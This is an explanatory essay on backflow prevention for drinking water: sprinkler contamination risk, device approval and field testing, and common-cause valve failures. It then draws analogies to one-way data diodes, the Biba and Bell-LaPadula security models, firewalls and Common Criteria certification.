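Home fire sprinklers are a harder case. Water may stand in their pipes for years, and backflow could carry some of it into the main. A strong barrier would stop it, but it would also make the sprinklers more expensive and reduce the pressure they need in a fire. Hart, Till and colleagues (1993) tried to weigh the danger of contamination against the danger from fire in *Backflow Protection for Residential Sprinkler Systems*, a study for the US Fire Administration.

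They began with 830, the average number of people who fell ill each year in reported outbreaks from community water systems in 1989 and 1990. They doubled it to allow for unreported cases and divided by the roughly 205 million Americans who lived in small dwellings, which gave a risk of about 8.2 illnesses per million people a year. To be cautious, they attributed all of these illnesses to household plumbing.

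They then estimated that a typical sprinkler system holds about 1.5 times as much water as the rest of a house's pipes, and assumed that the risk grows in proportion to the volume. Sprinklers without any valve would therefore raise the risk to 8.2 × 2.5 = 20.5 per million. With a valve on the sprinkler pipe, the added risk remains only in the fraction of cases in which the valve fails:

risk = 8.2 + (8.2 × 1.5 × failure rate)

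The result is 8.7 for a single check valve with an assumed failure rate of 4 percent. Hart and colleagues also calculated the risk if the same kind of valve protected the ordinary household supply as well.

| Valve | Illnesses per million people a year, valve on sprinkler pipe only | Same, valve protecting household supply too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Single check valve | 8.7 | 0.8 |
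| Double check assembly | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| Reduced-pressure assembly | 8.4 | 0.4 |

By comparison, fires in one- and two-family homes killed 3,370 people and injured 15,250 in 1990, a combined 91 deaths and injuries per million. Hart and colleagues used an estimate from Ruegg and Fuller's cost-benefit model that sprinklers would prevent 63 percent of the deaths and 44 percent of the injuries. Sprinklers in every home would then reduce the combined figure to about 48 per million. Hart and colleagues recommend the single check valve over the two stronger devices for individual homes, and the same protection for the household supply as for the sprinkler pipe.

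The fire risk in the calculation is the same with every valve, so the large gap between fire risk and illness risk does not settle which valve to use. Hart and colleagues argue that expensive valves may deter people from installing sprinklers, but they did not estimate how many. By their figures, if every home had sprinklers, choosing the single check valve over the double check assembly would cause about 60 more illnesses a year nationwide, while the sprinklers would prevent about 8,800 deaths and injuries. Even if a stomach illness counts as much as a death, the double check assembly would do more harm than good once it deterred about 0.7 percent of the households that would otherwise have installed sprinklers.

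That threshold depends on some weak assumptions. The number of illnesses may be much too low. Hart and colleagues cite an EPA count of 11,435 waterborne illnesses in 1987, almost 14 times the yearly figure they use, although that count may cover more kinds of water system. Using it would raise the threshold to about 9 percent of households. Attributing every outbreak to household plumbing, however, makes the threshold too high, since many outbreaks begin with failures in water treatment. None of the outbreaks they cite came from a sprinkler system.

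No field or laboratory data were available to support the link between volume and risk. Water that stands for years might contain fewer bacteria than water that stands overnight, because no fresh nutrients reach it, but it might also be worse. Estimates of how well sprinklers work also rest largely on expert judgement, since fewer than 0.5 percent of homes in the national fire data had sprinklers.

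The treatment of the valves is even less convincing. Hart and colleagues found no field data on single check valves, so they used the failure rate of the first valve in a double check assembly. But technicians test those assemblies regularly, whereas a single check valve in a basement could stay broken for decades. Hart and colleagues also counted a reduced-pressure assembly as failed whenever both of its check valves leaked, which ignores the protection from its relief valve. This is why the reduced-pressure assembly, the strongest device, looks slightly worse than the double check assembly.

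The recommendation is reasonable for the homes the study considers, which have copper or plastic pipes approved for drinking water and no other water source. It doesn't extend to sprinklers that contain antifreeze, or to steel pipes. The State Water Board's *Guidance on Cross-Connection Control Policy Handbook Requirements for Fire Protection Systems* (2025) cites research finding that black steel pipe can release lead into the water inside it.

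California now requires at least a double check assembly on most fire systems by 2034, and a reduced-pressure assembly or water air gap if the system contains chemicals or has another source of water. An older state law still exempts many simple sprinkler systems, and the board tells utilities to ask the local fire authorities whether the exemption applies. The board acknowledges that retrofits may be expensive and will probably require a study of the water pressure. In Santa Cruz, about 2,500 existing residential fire services did not meet the new rules, according to the Santa Cruz Water Department's *New Fire Service Backflow Device Installations* (2025).

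The state also lets low-hazard systems in homes go without the extra valve. To qualify, the house must have a single service connection and one meter, and the sprinkler pipes must be made of material certified for drinking water. The pipes must also form a loop that feeds a fixture in regular use, such as a toilet. Every flush then draws fresh water through the sprinkler pipes, so the water in them doesn't go stale.

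## How are backflow preventers tested, and how often do they fail?

Before utilities accept a model of backflow preventer, a laboratory tests samples of it to see whether the design works. After installation, a technician tests each device in place, usually once a year, because even a device of the right grade gives little protection if its valves no longer close. Most devices pass. But in the largest set of field tests described below, when the first valve of a pair leaked, the second was leaking too about 40 percent of the time.

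### Approving a model

The main American approval programme began as a response to ships pumping harbour water into the mains on shore during the Second World War. Docked naval and merchant vessels did this by accident, because people often neglected to protect the supply in the rush of wartime. Sherlin and Beausoliel recount that a group worried about backflow proposed a foundation at the University of Southern California (USC) to study it. The university set up the foundation in September 1944, and by 1948 it had published specifications for backflow preventers. Utilities and government agencies supported it with yearly memberships of $50 to $500. Makers of water equipment donated some of its laboratory equipment, a possible conflict of interest because the foundation judges manufacturers' products.

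In the 1970s, a manufacturer who wanted the foundation's approval first sent in drawings. If the design met the specification, the foundation's laboratory tested one device, or preferably three. *Guide Criteria for Laboratory Evaluation of Backflow Prevention Devices* (Sherlin, Beausoliel and Galowin, 1976) draws on the foundation's specification and a rival one to describe what such tests might involve for a reduced-pressure assembly. The laboratory would pick a device at random from the manufacturer's stock, fill it with water and hold it at twice its rated pressure (at least 300 psi) for five minutes. Any leak or damage would disqualify the device. The laboratory would then keep the doubled pressure on the outlet for ten minutes, with the supply side at atmospheric pressure.

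The proposal also includes tests of the zone between the two check valves, where the pressure must stay at least 2 psi below the supply whether or not water is flowing. The laboratory also props the outlet valve wide open, to imitate the worst possible leak, and sends water in from the customer's side. The relief valve must then drain the zone fast enough to keep its pressure at least 0.5 psi below the supply.

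A model that passed the foundation's laboratory tests then had a twelve-month trial in ordinary pipes. The manufacturer installed at least three devices of the same model and size at sites the foundation approved, and each device was tested every month. Any malfunction ended the trial, and the manufacturer had to correct the fault and restart the laboratory tests as if the model were a new product.

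The foundation did not allow trials on fire-protection lines, where water may stand still for a year, or on lines that always ran at full flow. It also ruled out any site where a failure could let something dangerous into the mains. That last rule is sensible for an unproven device, but together these rules kept the trials from covering some of the conditions in which an approved model may later have to work.

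Three devices are also too few to measure how reliable a decent design is. Suppose that one in five devices of some model breaks down within a year, which would be a very poor record. All three in the trial would survive about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the model would pass. A model with a yearly failure rate of 4 percent would pass 88 percent of the time. The trial can still expose a design that jams in ordinary water.

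The American Society of Sanitary Engineering, which ran another approval programme, required no field trial. One of three independent laboratories tested the product, and the manufacturer had to show every year that it had made no relevant change. Sherlin and Beausoliel's most urgent recommendations included a study of whether device models that had been through a field trial were more reliable than others. They also suggested that regularly testing installed devices might protect the Navy more reliably than approving models did.

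The USC foundation can withdraw its approval. Chang (2025), the foundation's chief engineer, explains in the slide deck *Evolution of Backflow Prevention Assembly Field Testing Procedures* that manufacturers must periodically resubmit selected assemblies. If a manufacturer fails to provide one, the foundation suspends its approval until the assembly passes. The foundation also publishes a list of formerly approved models, with their approval and removal dates. It removed some because the manufacturer stopped making them, and others for cause.

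### The field test

Most owners of a testable assembly have to arrange a field test every year, generally by a certified tester. Twelve months was already the most common interval among the port cities and other agencies the Navy surveyed in 1968, though some tested every six months.

The tester's main tool is a gauge that shows the difference in pressure between two points. It must be accurate because the limits are so narrow. If it reads half a psi too high, a relief valve that opens at 1.5 psi would appear to open at 2.0 and would pass. The way a tester holds the gauge can also affect the result. According to Chang, the foundation's manual has recommended a yearly accuracy check of the gauge since its 1985 edition, which also instructed testers to notify the customer, identify the assembly and inspect it before starting.

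The City of Wilton Manors' *Backflow Assembly Tests Fact Sheet* (2024), from a small city in Florida, lists four readings for a reduced-pressure assembly.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inlet valve | Holds tight |
| Relief valve | Opens before the gauge drops below 2.0 psi |
| Outlet valve | Holds tight against backpressure |
| Inlet valve | Reads 5.0 psi or higher |

In a typical test, the technician closes the shutoff valve on the building's side so that no water flows, then connects one of the gauge's hoses to the supply side and another to the zone. The gauge shows how much lower the pressure is in the zone than on the supply side. The difference shrinks if the inlet valve leaks and stays steady if it holds.

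To test the relief valve, the technician lets a little supply water into the zone through the gauge, which slowly lowers the pressure difference, and notes the reading at the first drip. If it is below 2.0 psi, the relief valve opens too late and the assembly fails. To test the outlet valve, the technician uses a hose to apply supply pressure to the building's side of the valve, simulating a pump pushing back. Any leak raises the pressure in the zone. Finally, the technician records the pressure difference the inlet valve maintains by itself. A reading of 5.0 psi leaves a 3 psi margin above the relief valve's limit.

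A double check assembly needs only two readings, because it has no relief valve. Each check valve must hold at least 1.0 psi. A pressure vacuum breaker also needs two readings. Its air inlet must open before the gauge drops below 1.0 psi, and its check valve must hold at least 1.0 psi.

The test takes about ten minutes, according to the City of Wilton Manors. A failed assembly often needs only a good cleaning. Otherwise the plumber replaces the rubber parts, which many testers carry on their trucks, and tests the assembly again. For pipes up to two inches, all this usually takes less than an hour. The plumber then files the report with the city, which charges $28. With this care, an assembly should last 20 to 50 years, and the city advises against replacing one unless its body is damaged or parts are no longer available.

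The procedure has changed several times, partly because earlier versions left too much to the tester's judgment. For decades, testers checked the valves of a double check assembly by applying pressure from the customer's side and looking for a leak. In the slides, Chang asks how much pressure they should apply and how much leakage is too much. High pressure from the customer's side may also press a worn disc against its seat and hide a leak that would appear at low pressure. In 1993 the foundation's manual reversed the direction of the test. The valve now has to hold back a small pressure in the normal direction of flow, which shows that its spring closes it before the flow reverses.

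A test can still pass an assembly that would fail in use. The relief valve may sit still for months and begin to stick. If the tester opens and closes it once before taking the reading, it tends to open more easily afterwards, perhaps enough to turn a fail into a pass. When a main breaks, the valve has to open without that exercise, so Chang wants testers to record the first opening. Testers can accidentally open the valve before the reading, for example by letting air out of the gauge carelessly or by testing the check valves first.

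The number of hoses also affects the test. Testers can measure a double check assembly with one hose or two, but Chang warns that the two-hose method is accurate only if both check valves hold and the shutoff valve on the building's side is completely tight, so it is less reliable when the assembly is faulty. The one-hose method works even if the shutoff valves leak. For the reduced-pressure assembly, the foundation prefers two hoses, because with one hose the relief valve opens at a low pressure instead of its normal working pressure.

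### How often testers find both valves leaking

Sherlin and Beausoliel wanted to know how often both check valves in a reduced-pressure assembly leak at the same time. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had computer records on more than 3,000 backflow preventers, but extracting the answer would have required a new program. Sherlin and Beausoliel instead obtained smaller sets of results from the insurer Factory Mutual and from Tacoma, Washington, whose data covered two and a half years of yearly tests.

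Hart and colleagues, in their study of home sprinklers, used a larger set of test results from the Pacific Northwest section of the American Water Works Association, an organisation of water utilities. In 1988 the section summarised about 6,000 tests from a three-year period. The rates below are for devices of three quarters of an inch to one inch, the usual size for a house.

| Source | Device | Both check valves leaking | Rate |
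|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma | Reduced-pressure assembly | 1 of 114 tests | 0.9% |
| Tacoma | Double check assembly | 2 of 59 tests | 3.4% |
| Factory Mutual | Double check assembly | 4 of 1,032 assemblies | 0.4% |
| Pacific Northwest | Reduced-pressure assembly | Share of tests only | 1.8% |
| Pacific Northwest | Double check assembly | Share of tests only | 1.6% |

In the Pacific Northwest, testers also found the first valve of a double check assembly leaking in 4.0 percent of tests.

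The Tacoma samples are too small to compare the two devices. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could be from almost zero to nearly 5 percent for the device with one failure in 114 tests, and from 0.4 to almost 12 percent for the one with two in 59. Both ranges include the rates from the Pacific Northwest.

Factory Mutual's result is harder to reconcile with the others. At a rate of 1.6 percent, about 17 of its 1,032 assemblies should have had two leaking valves, but only four did, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Since the company insures against fire, many of its assemblies were probably on sprinkler lines, where water seldom flows and so carries in less grit. They may also have been larger than the household sizes in the Pacific Northwest figures, or its inspectors may have defined a leak differently.

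The 1.8 percent figure for the reduced-pressure assembly does not account for its relief valve, which may still protect the supply. But relief valves can fail too. In Tacoma's 114 tests, several relief valves failed, while only one assembly had leaks in both check valves.

The published failure rates also depend on what testers record. Cleaning fixes many failures, so if testers clean an assembly first and report only the final test, any earlier failure goes unrecorded and the published rates will be too low. The Pacific Northwest summary dates from 1988, so its rates may not apply to the models that utilities install now.

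### Why two valves fail together

If the two valves in a double check assembly failed independently, the chance of finding both leaking would be the chance for one valve multiplied by itself:

4% × 4% = 0.16%

Testers in the Pacific Northwest found both valves leaking in 1.6 percent of assemblies. The first valve leaked in 4.0 percent, so the second valve also leaked in 40 percent of those assemblies (1.6 ÷ 4.0), ten times the 4 percent expected if the valves leaked independently.

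The most likely explanation is common-cause failure, in which one event or condition disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The two valves sit a few inches apart in the same pipe. They are usually the same age, carry the same water and depend on the same owner for maintenance. If a repair to the main sends rust down the pipe, some of it may lodge under both discs. Debris caused the leaks in the one reduced-pressure assembly in Tacoma that had two leaking valves. Chang lists rust, debris, rags and a pair of pants among the things that can hold a check valve open. His next slides show valves spaced farther apart, presumably so that one object can't foul both.

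The calculation assumes that the second valve leaks as often as the first. It might leak more often, but to produce the 1.6 percent without any common cause it would have to leak in 40 percent of tests, which is hard to believe.

A more serious objection is that the assemblies were not all alike. Suppose that one in ten was on a pipe with gritty water, where each valve had a 40 percent chance of leaking, and that the rest never leaked at all. Even if the two valves in each gritty pipe failed quite independently of each other, the totals would be:

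first valve leaking: 10% × 40% = 4%

both valves leaking: 10% × 40% × 40% = 1.6%

These are exactly the rates in the study, so the figures can't show whether single events disable both valves together or whether a few bad sites wear out each valve separately. Either way, the second valve gives the neighbours much less extra protection than 0.16 percent suggests. The difference matters to the utility because it can find bad sites from their test records and give them more attention, while a burst of rust could happen at any site.

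A strainer ahead of the assembly would help in both cases by catching debris before it reaches either valve. In 1976, the American Society of Sanitary Engineering recommended strainers for reduced-pressure assemblies, but other standards did not, and some engineers thought that strainers reduced the pressure too much. A third check valve in the same pipe would probably add less protection than its own failure rate suggests, because the same grit could reach it. Similarly, two software filters around an AI system might share a weakness if the same company wrote both.

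### How long a failure lasts

A double check assembly gives no sign of failure, so a fault lasts until the next test. The time between tests therefore matters as much as the failure rate.

Let r be the failure rate per year and T the number of years between tests. If r is small and constant, the chance that a device fails between one test and the next is about rT. The failure is as likely to happen early in that period as late, so on average it lasts for half the period, T/2, before a tester finds it. The expected time out of order between two tests is rT × T/2. Dividing by T gives the share of the time that the device is out of order:

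share of time out of order ≈ rT/2

If yearly tests find a fault in 4 percent of devices, r is about 0.04.

| Fault | r | Out of order with yearly tests | Out of order with half-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valve of a double check assembly leaks | 0.04 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Both valves of a double check assembly leak | 0.016 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

In a city with 10,000 double check assemblies, about 80 would have two leaking valves at any moment if all were tested once a year, and about 40 if all were tested twice a year. The second round would add 10,000 tests a year. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours of work, not counting travel and repairs.

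The benefit of the extra tests depends on why the valves fail. If each valve failed independently at a rate r of 4 percent a year, the chance that both were leaking at time t after the last test would be (rt)². The average over the interval T between tests is r²T²/3, or 0.053 percent with yearly tests and 0.013 percent with half-yearly ones, so halving the interval would cut the unprotected time to a quarter. When one event disables both valves at once, halving the interval only halves the unprotected time. Common-cause failure therefore reduces both the protection the second valve adds and the benefit of frequent tests.

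The formula overstates the problem for very unreliable devices. With r equal to 1 and yearly tests, it gives 50 percent, while the exact figure for a constant failure rate is 37 percent. It also assumes that every test is accurate and that repairs follow immediately. A fault that the test can't detect may last for years, however often the device is tested.

Assuming a constant failure rate is another simplification. Old rubber may fail more often than new, and debris is likely to arrive in bursts. A broken main can cause backsiphonage and may also stir up the rust that holds a valve open. If so, an assembly is more likely to be out of order during a reversal of pressure than at other times, and the 0.8 percent estimate is too low for those reversals.

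### What the tests left out

In 1976, no standard for reduced-pressure or double check assemblies required a laboratory test with a vacuum at the inlet, although utilities relied on both devices to stop backsiphonage. The standard for a much cheaper preventer, with a simple air vent between its check valves, did require a backsiphonage test. This was one reason Sherlin and Beausoliel tested a reduced-pressure assembly with both check valves wired open.

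In one experiment, testers took a three-quarter-inch device that had passed the usual checks and put wires 0.042 inches thick, cut from paper clips, under the valve seats. They applied a strong vacuum to the inlet and a backpressure of only 1.31 psi to the outlet. On average, 0.029 gallons a minute flowed back into the supply pipe, while the open relief valve discharged 1.85 gallons a minute, well within its capacity. About one part in 65 of the leaking water therefore entered the supply pipe.

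That is a small leak, but a main can stay broken for hours. In Uintah Highlands, 2.5 gallons of weedkiller entered the mains. At 0.029 gallons a minute, that much would flow back in 86 minutes.

Sherlin and Beausoliel traced the leak to the relief valve's opening. Air should enter through this opening and relieve the vacuum, but the water pouring out obstructed it. The zone stayed full of water, and the vacuum pulled some of it through the leaking inlet valve. They thought that only air would have reached the inlet valve if the zone had a different shape and a separate opening for air.

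The experiment used a single device, and such fouling may be rare. The manufacturer required a strainer upstream, and the experimenters had trouble keeping the wire in place across the inlet valve's two seats. The soft rubber gradually closed around the wire, so the leak shrank from 0.034 to 0.025 gallons a minute over three runs. The National Bureau of Standards found no backflow in its 1952 test, but it used thinner wire and a weaker vacuum. Sherlin and Beausoliel thought the thicker wire would probably have caused backflow in that test too.

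An earlier experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in Tennessee, had a much more reassuring result. The laboratory wanted to connect drinking water to buildings that handled radioactive liquids, but its deputy director had banned reduced-pressure assemblies until somebody showed they were safe enough. Existing tests relied on pressure gauges, which might miss the tiny amounts of backflow that matter with radioactive material.

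Baird, Sanford and Cristy (1963), in *Evaluation of a Reduced Pressure Backflow Preventer Using Activation Analysis*, therefore used a chemical tracer. They filled the pipe on the customer's side with a solution of 130 million parts per billion manganese, and the supply side with drinking water. They then put the device through five trials: 24 hours standing still, low pressure on the supply side, a vacuum on the supply side, and 40 pressure shocks on each side in turn. After each trial they drained the supply side and tested for manganese by activation analysis, which makes the atoms in a sample radioactive so instruments can identify them. The method could detect as little as 0.2 parts per billion.

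They concluded that no detectable backflow had occurred, and expressed the result as a protection factor, the concentration on the customer's side divided by the concentration that backflow produces on the supply side. Since they had detected none, they used the detection limit:

130,000,000 ÷ 0.2 = 650 million

Under one proposed rule, an engineer divides the contaminant's concentration in the building by the highest concentration allowed in drinking water. The device is safe enough if the result is smaller than its protection factor.

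One of Baird and colleagues' results doesn't fit their conclusion as neatly. Manganese dissolved out of the metal parts, so they repeated every trial with plain water instead of the solution. After the shocks on the supply side, the water there contained about 5 parts per billion of manganese with the solution but only 2.7 with plain water, a difference more than ten times the detection limit. They did not count this as backflow, because anything flowing back would have had to pass through the zone between the valves, which contained slightly less manganese than the supply side. They may well be right, but even if the whole difference was backflow, the protection factor would still be above 50 million.

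Oak Ridge tested only a device in good working order. Its committee chose not to test damaged or fouled devices because it considered radioactive contamination so serious that the laboratory could tolerate only properly working devices that were inspected frequently. Baird and colleagues mention an earlier test of a damaged device, described in a 1952 report from Detroit's plumbing laboratory. That preventer was not approved because it let water flow backward after testers put chips on the valve seats and removed the relief valve's spring.

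The protection factor of 650 million applies to a sound device, and the figure of 0.029 gallons a minute to one with two fouled valves under the worst combination of pressures. For an assembly in a basement, the chance of fouling probably matters much more than whether the factor is 650 million or 50 million. Sherlin and Beausoliel proposed a new standard test that combines the two approaches. A laboratory would put a measurable tracer on the customer's side of any kind of backflow preventer, run the device through the conditions it would meet in service, including backsiphonage, and check whether any tracer reached the supply.

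## What is the computing equivalent of a one-way valve?

The closest equivalent is the data diode, a one-way hardware link between networks. Anyone who installs one must first decide which direction to block, depending on whether the aim is to keep harmful data out or secrets in. Computer scientists in the 1970s wrote a separate set of rules for each aim.

### Rules for secrets and rules for trust

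Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, wanted a mathematical guarantee that no program on a shared military computer could reach information without the right clearance. In the developed form of their model, every program and file has a secrecy level. A program may read only files at its own level or below and write only to files at its own level or above.

The rule against writing to lower files guards against Trojan horses, which are programs with hidden functions that their users would not have chosen. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, ordinary operating systems could not stop someone with a lower clearance from using a Trojan horse to trick a Top Secret user into releasing information. The rule prevents the program from copying secrets into a lower file. It also stops a general's program from updating a public notice, which is why it looks odd.

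Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. He wanted to protect integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly altered a program or its data. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes, which can't be very secret because many unimportant programs need to read it. But military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. Biba therefore gave each program and file an integrity level, separate from its secrecy level.

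| | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | Files at its own level or lower | Files at its own level or higher |
| A program may write to | Files at its own level or higher | Files at its own level or lower |
| Information can move | Upward or level | Downward or level |

The last row follows from the other two. Suppose a program P reads file A and then writes to file B. Under Biba's rules, with i standing for the integrity level:

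i(B) ≤ i(P) ≤ i(A)

File B can't rank above file A, and neither can any later file in the chain, because each step can only keep the level the same or lower it.

Water protection follows Biba's integrity model. Drinking water is not secret, so it may go anywhere, but nothing of lower quality may come back. Biba wrote of "contaminated" data and compared one kind of attack to poison hidden in food. His two rules match the two kinds of backflow. The ban on writing upward corresponds to stopping backpressure, and the ban on reading downward corresponds to stopping backsiphonage.

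Biba also described a looser version, the ring policy, which bans writing upward but lets programs read anything, so each program has to check what it reads. It is like a preventer that stops only backpressure. Another version, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read lower-quality data, but the program then drops to that level and can no longer change anything above it. Biba thought this had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and would have to restart.

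The strict rules have a drawback too, because they stop trusted programs from reading many files. Under these rules, a pumping station's control software could not read a weather forecast from the internet. The guarantee also holds only if somebody has assigned the levels correctly. Biba's rules can't correct a bad file that already has a high level, just as a backflow preventer can't help if the treatment plant sends out bad water.

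### Which way should the barrier face?

The same diode can serve either purpose. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes two uses for a diode made by the Dutch company Fox Crypto. In the first, the diode points into a secret network, so email, software updates and intercepted telephone traffic can enter but no secrets can leave. In the second, it points out of an industrial plant, so people outside can watch the process in real time but cannot influence it.

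A diode gives no protection if it points the wrong way for its purpose. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to analyse patient records that must stay accurate and confidential. A diode from the hospital to the AI system keeps the system's errors out of the records but doesn't keep the data the hospital sends secret. Reversing the diode keeps the records secret from the system but lets its errors in. If the hospital strictly applied both the Biba and Bell-LaPadula models, and treated the AI side as less trusted and less cleared, Biba would forbid all traffic into the hospital and Bell-LaPadula would forbid all traffic out. Only a network air gap, with no link between the two sides, would satisfy both models.

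### How a data diode works

The Fort Fox diode is a sealed aluminium box between two optical fibre networks. According to *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023), light from the sending network falls on a photodiode, which converts it into an electrical signal. The signal crosses the box to a light source, which sends it as light into the fibre on the receiving side. The port on that side cannot convert incoming light into a signal, so light sent back up the fibre has no effect. The box contains no software, memory or settings, and comes in 1 and 10 gigabit-per-second versions.

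A data diode is more like an air gap in plumbing than a check valve, because it has no reverse path that a fault could hold open. If its light source burns out, data stops flowing in the permitted direction and still can't flow in the other.

Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built from about $70 worth of parts. It uses two media converters, small boxes that link an ordinary network cable to optical fibre. A splitter sends some of the light from the sender's converter to the receiver and some back to the sender's own input. Without this loop, the automatic procedure that sets up an Ethernet link would fail, and no data would flow. No fibre leads out of the receiving converter's transmitter, which the researchers covered with electrical tape.

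Anyone with access to the $70 version could peel off the tape and plug in a fibre, much as maintenance men have piped across water air gaps. The Fort Fox box is harder to defeat this way because its function is fixed at the factory, but somebody could still run a cable around it.

### Why a firewall is not a diode

A firewall is a device or program that checks traffic between networks against a list of rules and blocks whatever the rules forbid. An administrator can set it to allow only connections that the trusted side opens, but data can still flow both ways because replies come back over the same connection. In the pumping station example, the script that fetches the AI system's files every night would still work through such a firewall. Like Biba's ring policy, the firewall stops backpressure but not backsiphonage. With a diode, the script's request might go out, but no file could return.

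An administrator could write stricter firewall rules that discard all incoming data, but the rules would still be software, which can be changed. Story and den Besten point out that an attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall could take it over and rewrite its rules. A firewall is therefore closer to a motorised valve with a network connection, which stays shut until it receives a command to open. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on industrial control systems, draws the same distinction, attributing a diode's stronger guarantee to physical law rather than digital logic.

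The difference matters more now that AI is speeding up the discovery of unknown software flaws, as Story and den Besten note. But most work requires two-way traffic, which a firewall can carry, so replacing every firewall with a diode would stop a great deal of legitimate work. An administrator can also adjust a firewall in minutes when needs change.

### The cost of losing replies

A customer loses mains pressure behind an air gap, and a sender similarly gets no replies through a data diode. The operator needs extra software on both sides of the diode to make up for the missing replies.

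Most programs send data with the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which depends on replies. The two computers exchange three short messages to open a connection, and the receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives. If an acknowledgment doesn't come, the sender transmits again. A diode blocks all replies, so an ordinary program would give up before sending any data.

The usual solution is a pair of stand-in programs, which *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* describes for common industrial protocols. On the sending side, one program imitates the distant receiver. It completes the opening exchange, acknowledges the data and passes it to the diode in a form that needs no reply. On the receiving side, a second program imitates the sender and opens a new connection to the real receiver. Replies from the real receiver stop at this second program. The sender's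 acknowledgment therefore confirms only that the data reached the sending side of the diode.

A one-way link can even keep the sender from finding the receiver. A computer on a local network normally requests another computer's hardware address and waits for a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address by hand for some programs.

### How much data gets lost

To measure the losses, Story and den Besten sent a billion bits of random data (125 megabytes) across their diode and compared it with what arrived. They did this 10,000 times for each setting of each program. The table shows some of the results for two small computers running Linux.

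| Program | Protection against loss | Transfers that arrived intact | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 seconds |
| UDPcast, at up to 750 megabits per second | None | 76.99% | 1.90 seconds |
| UDPcast, at up to 750 megabits per second | 32 extra packets for every 128 | 100% | 3.98 seconds |
| lidi | 2% extra data | 99.29% | 1.11 seconds |
| lidi | 50% extra data | 100% | 1.61 seconds |
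| pydiode | None, everything sent once | 99.62% | 1.21 seconds |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 seconds |

The link could carry a gigabit per second. The fastest reliable setting, lidi with 50 percent extra data, delivered about 620 megabits per second, and pydiode, which the two researchers wrote themselves, about 425. (Netcat's time includes a second of waiting at the end of each transfer.)

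In tests with a bare-bones program on Linux, a slow receiving program, rather than the fibre, caused 99.99 percent of packet losses. Arriving packets wait in a small area of memory, and when it is full, the computer discards new ones. Only eight of 18,484 failed transfers happened without such an overflow. On an ordinary connection, the sender would slow down or try again, but across a diode it keeps transmitting.

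Sending more slowly did not always help. One version of the bare-bones program delivered 99.6 percent of transfers intact at full speed but only 33 percent at 500 megabits per second. Having the receiving program write its output in a separate thread was more effective, because the program could keep collecting packets while it wrote.

UDPcast and lidi also use error-correcting codes. The sender calculates extra packets from the data, and the receiver can use them to reconstruct missing data, as long as not too much is missing at once. This is why UDPcast occasionally failed with 8 or 16 extra packets for every 128 but did not fail with 32 at moderate speeds.

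Pydiode uses plain repetition, sending a hundred packets and then the same hundred again before moving on. Losses come in bursts, and in the researchers' tests on Apple computers a burst could lose up to 80 packets in a row. If each packet were followed immediately by its copy, one burst would often destroy both. Two check valves a few inches apart in a gritty pipe have the same problem, and the remedy is similar in both cases, which is to put more distance between the original and the backup.

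Although all 10,000 trials succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. A plant that sent a batch of this size every minute would send 525,600 a year, so up to about 160 might fail. Pydiode ends each transfer with a digital fingerprint of the data, which the receiver uses to check whether everything arrived correctly. If something didn't, the receiver has no way to send a request for another copy. An engineer could phone the plant to request one, but the call would be a return path.

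The computers on either side can also fail. When Story and den Besten sent very long streams between Mac minis, the machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. If the receiving machine crashes, the sender keeps transmitting even though nothing is receiving the data. An operator who relies on the data therefore needs an alarm on the receiving side that goes off when the data stops.

### What a certificate covers

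Licensed laboratories evaluate commercial diodes under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which states what the product should do and under what conditions. The laboratory checks the product against this document, and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. The seven assurance levels reflect how thoroughly the laboratory checked the manufacturer's claims, not how many dangers the product protects against.

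The Fort Fox diode is certified at EAL7+, which is the highest level, requiring a formally verified design, plus two additions. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, a Danish manufacturer, announced the same level for its own diode, with approval from Germany's federal office for information security. A diode probably suits this scrutiny because it has so little to verify. Fort Fox's entire policy is that information may flow from upstream to downstream and not back.

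In 2023, the Dutch laboratory Riscure spent ten days testing both versions of the Fort Fox diode for any signal from the receiving side that could reach the diode's other connections. The diode passed. Like the approval of a backflow preventer model, this was a test of samples, so it can't show whether a particular customer has installed the diode correctly.

Ton also states that the certificate applies only to the exact versions the laboratory evaluated, and that the diode is "critically dependent" on secure delivery and on the place where it operates. Ton says customers should decide for themselves how long to wait before requesting a new assessment. The previous certificate dated from 2018, five years earlier. Arbit's certificate covers the evaluated hardware platform, so a buyer can't assume it also covers the software on either side.

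Other countries don't have to accept the full result either. Under the international agreement on the Common Criteria, members generally recognise each other's certificates only up to level 2. A separate European agreement covers certificates up to level 4, and higher for some kinds of product.

Governments add their own requirements. *Diodes*, from New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), requires agencies to choose the diodes for their one-way gateways from a table of approved devices. More highly classified networks need diodes with higher assurance levels, much as New York matches backflow preventers to the hazard.

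Australia treats the data diode as one part of a larger barrier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025) requires a cross-domain solution wherever a secret or top secret network connects to a network from another security domain. A cross-domain solution is a system of several components that controls access or transfers between the two networks. It must have separate paths for data going up and data going down, each with its own security functions. Other guidance from the Directorate (2025) lists data diodes and content filters as separate items among the common components.

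The Australian rules also include something like a field test. Agencies must test every gateway after any configuration change and at least every six months. An outside assessor must examine each gateway at least every two years.

### What a diode does not control

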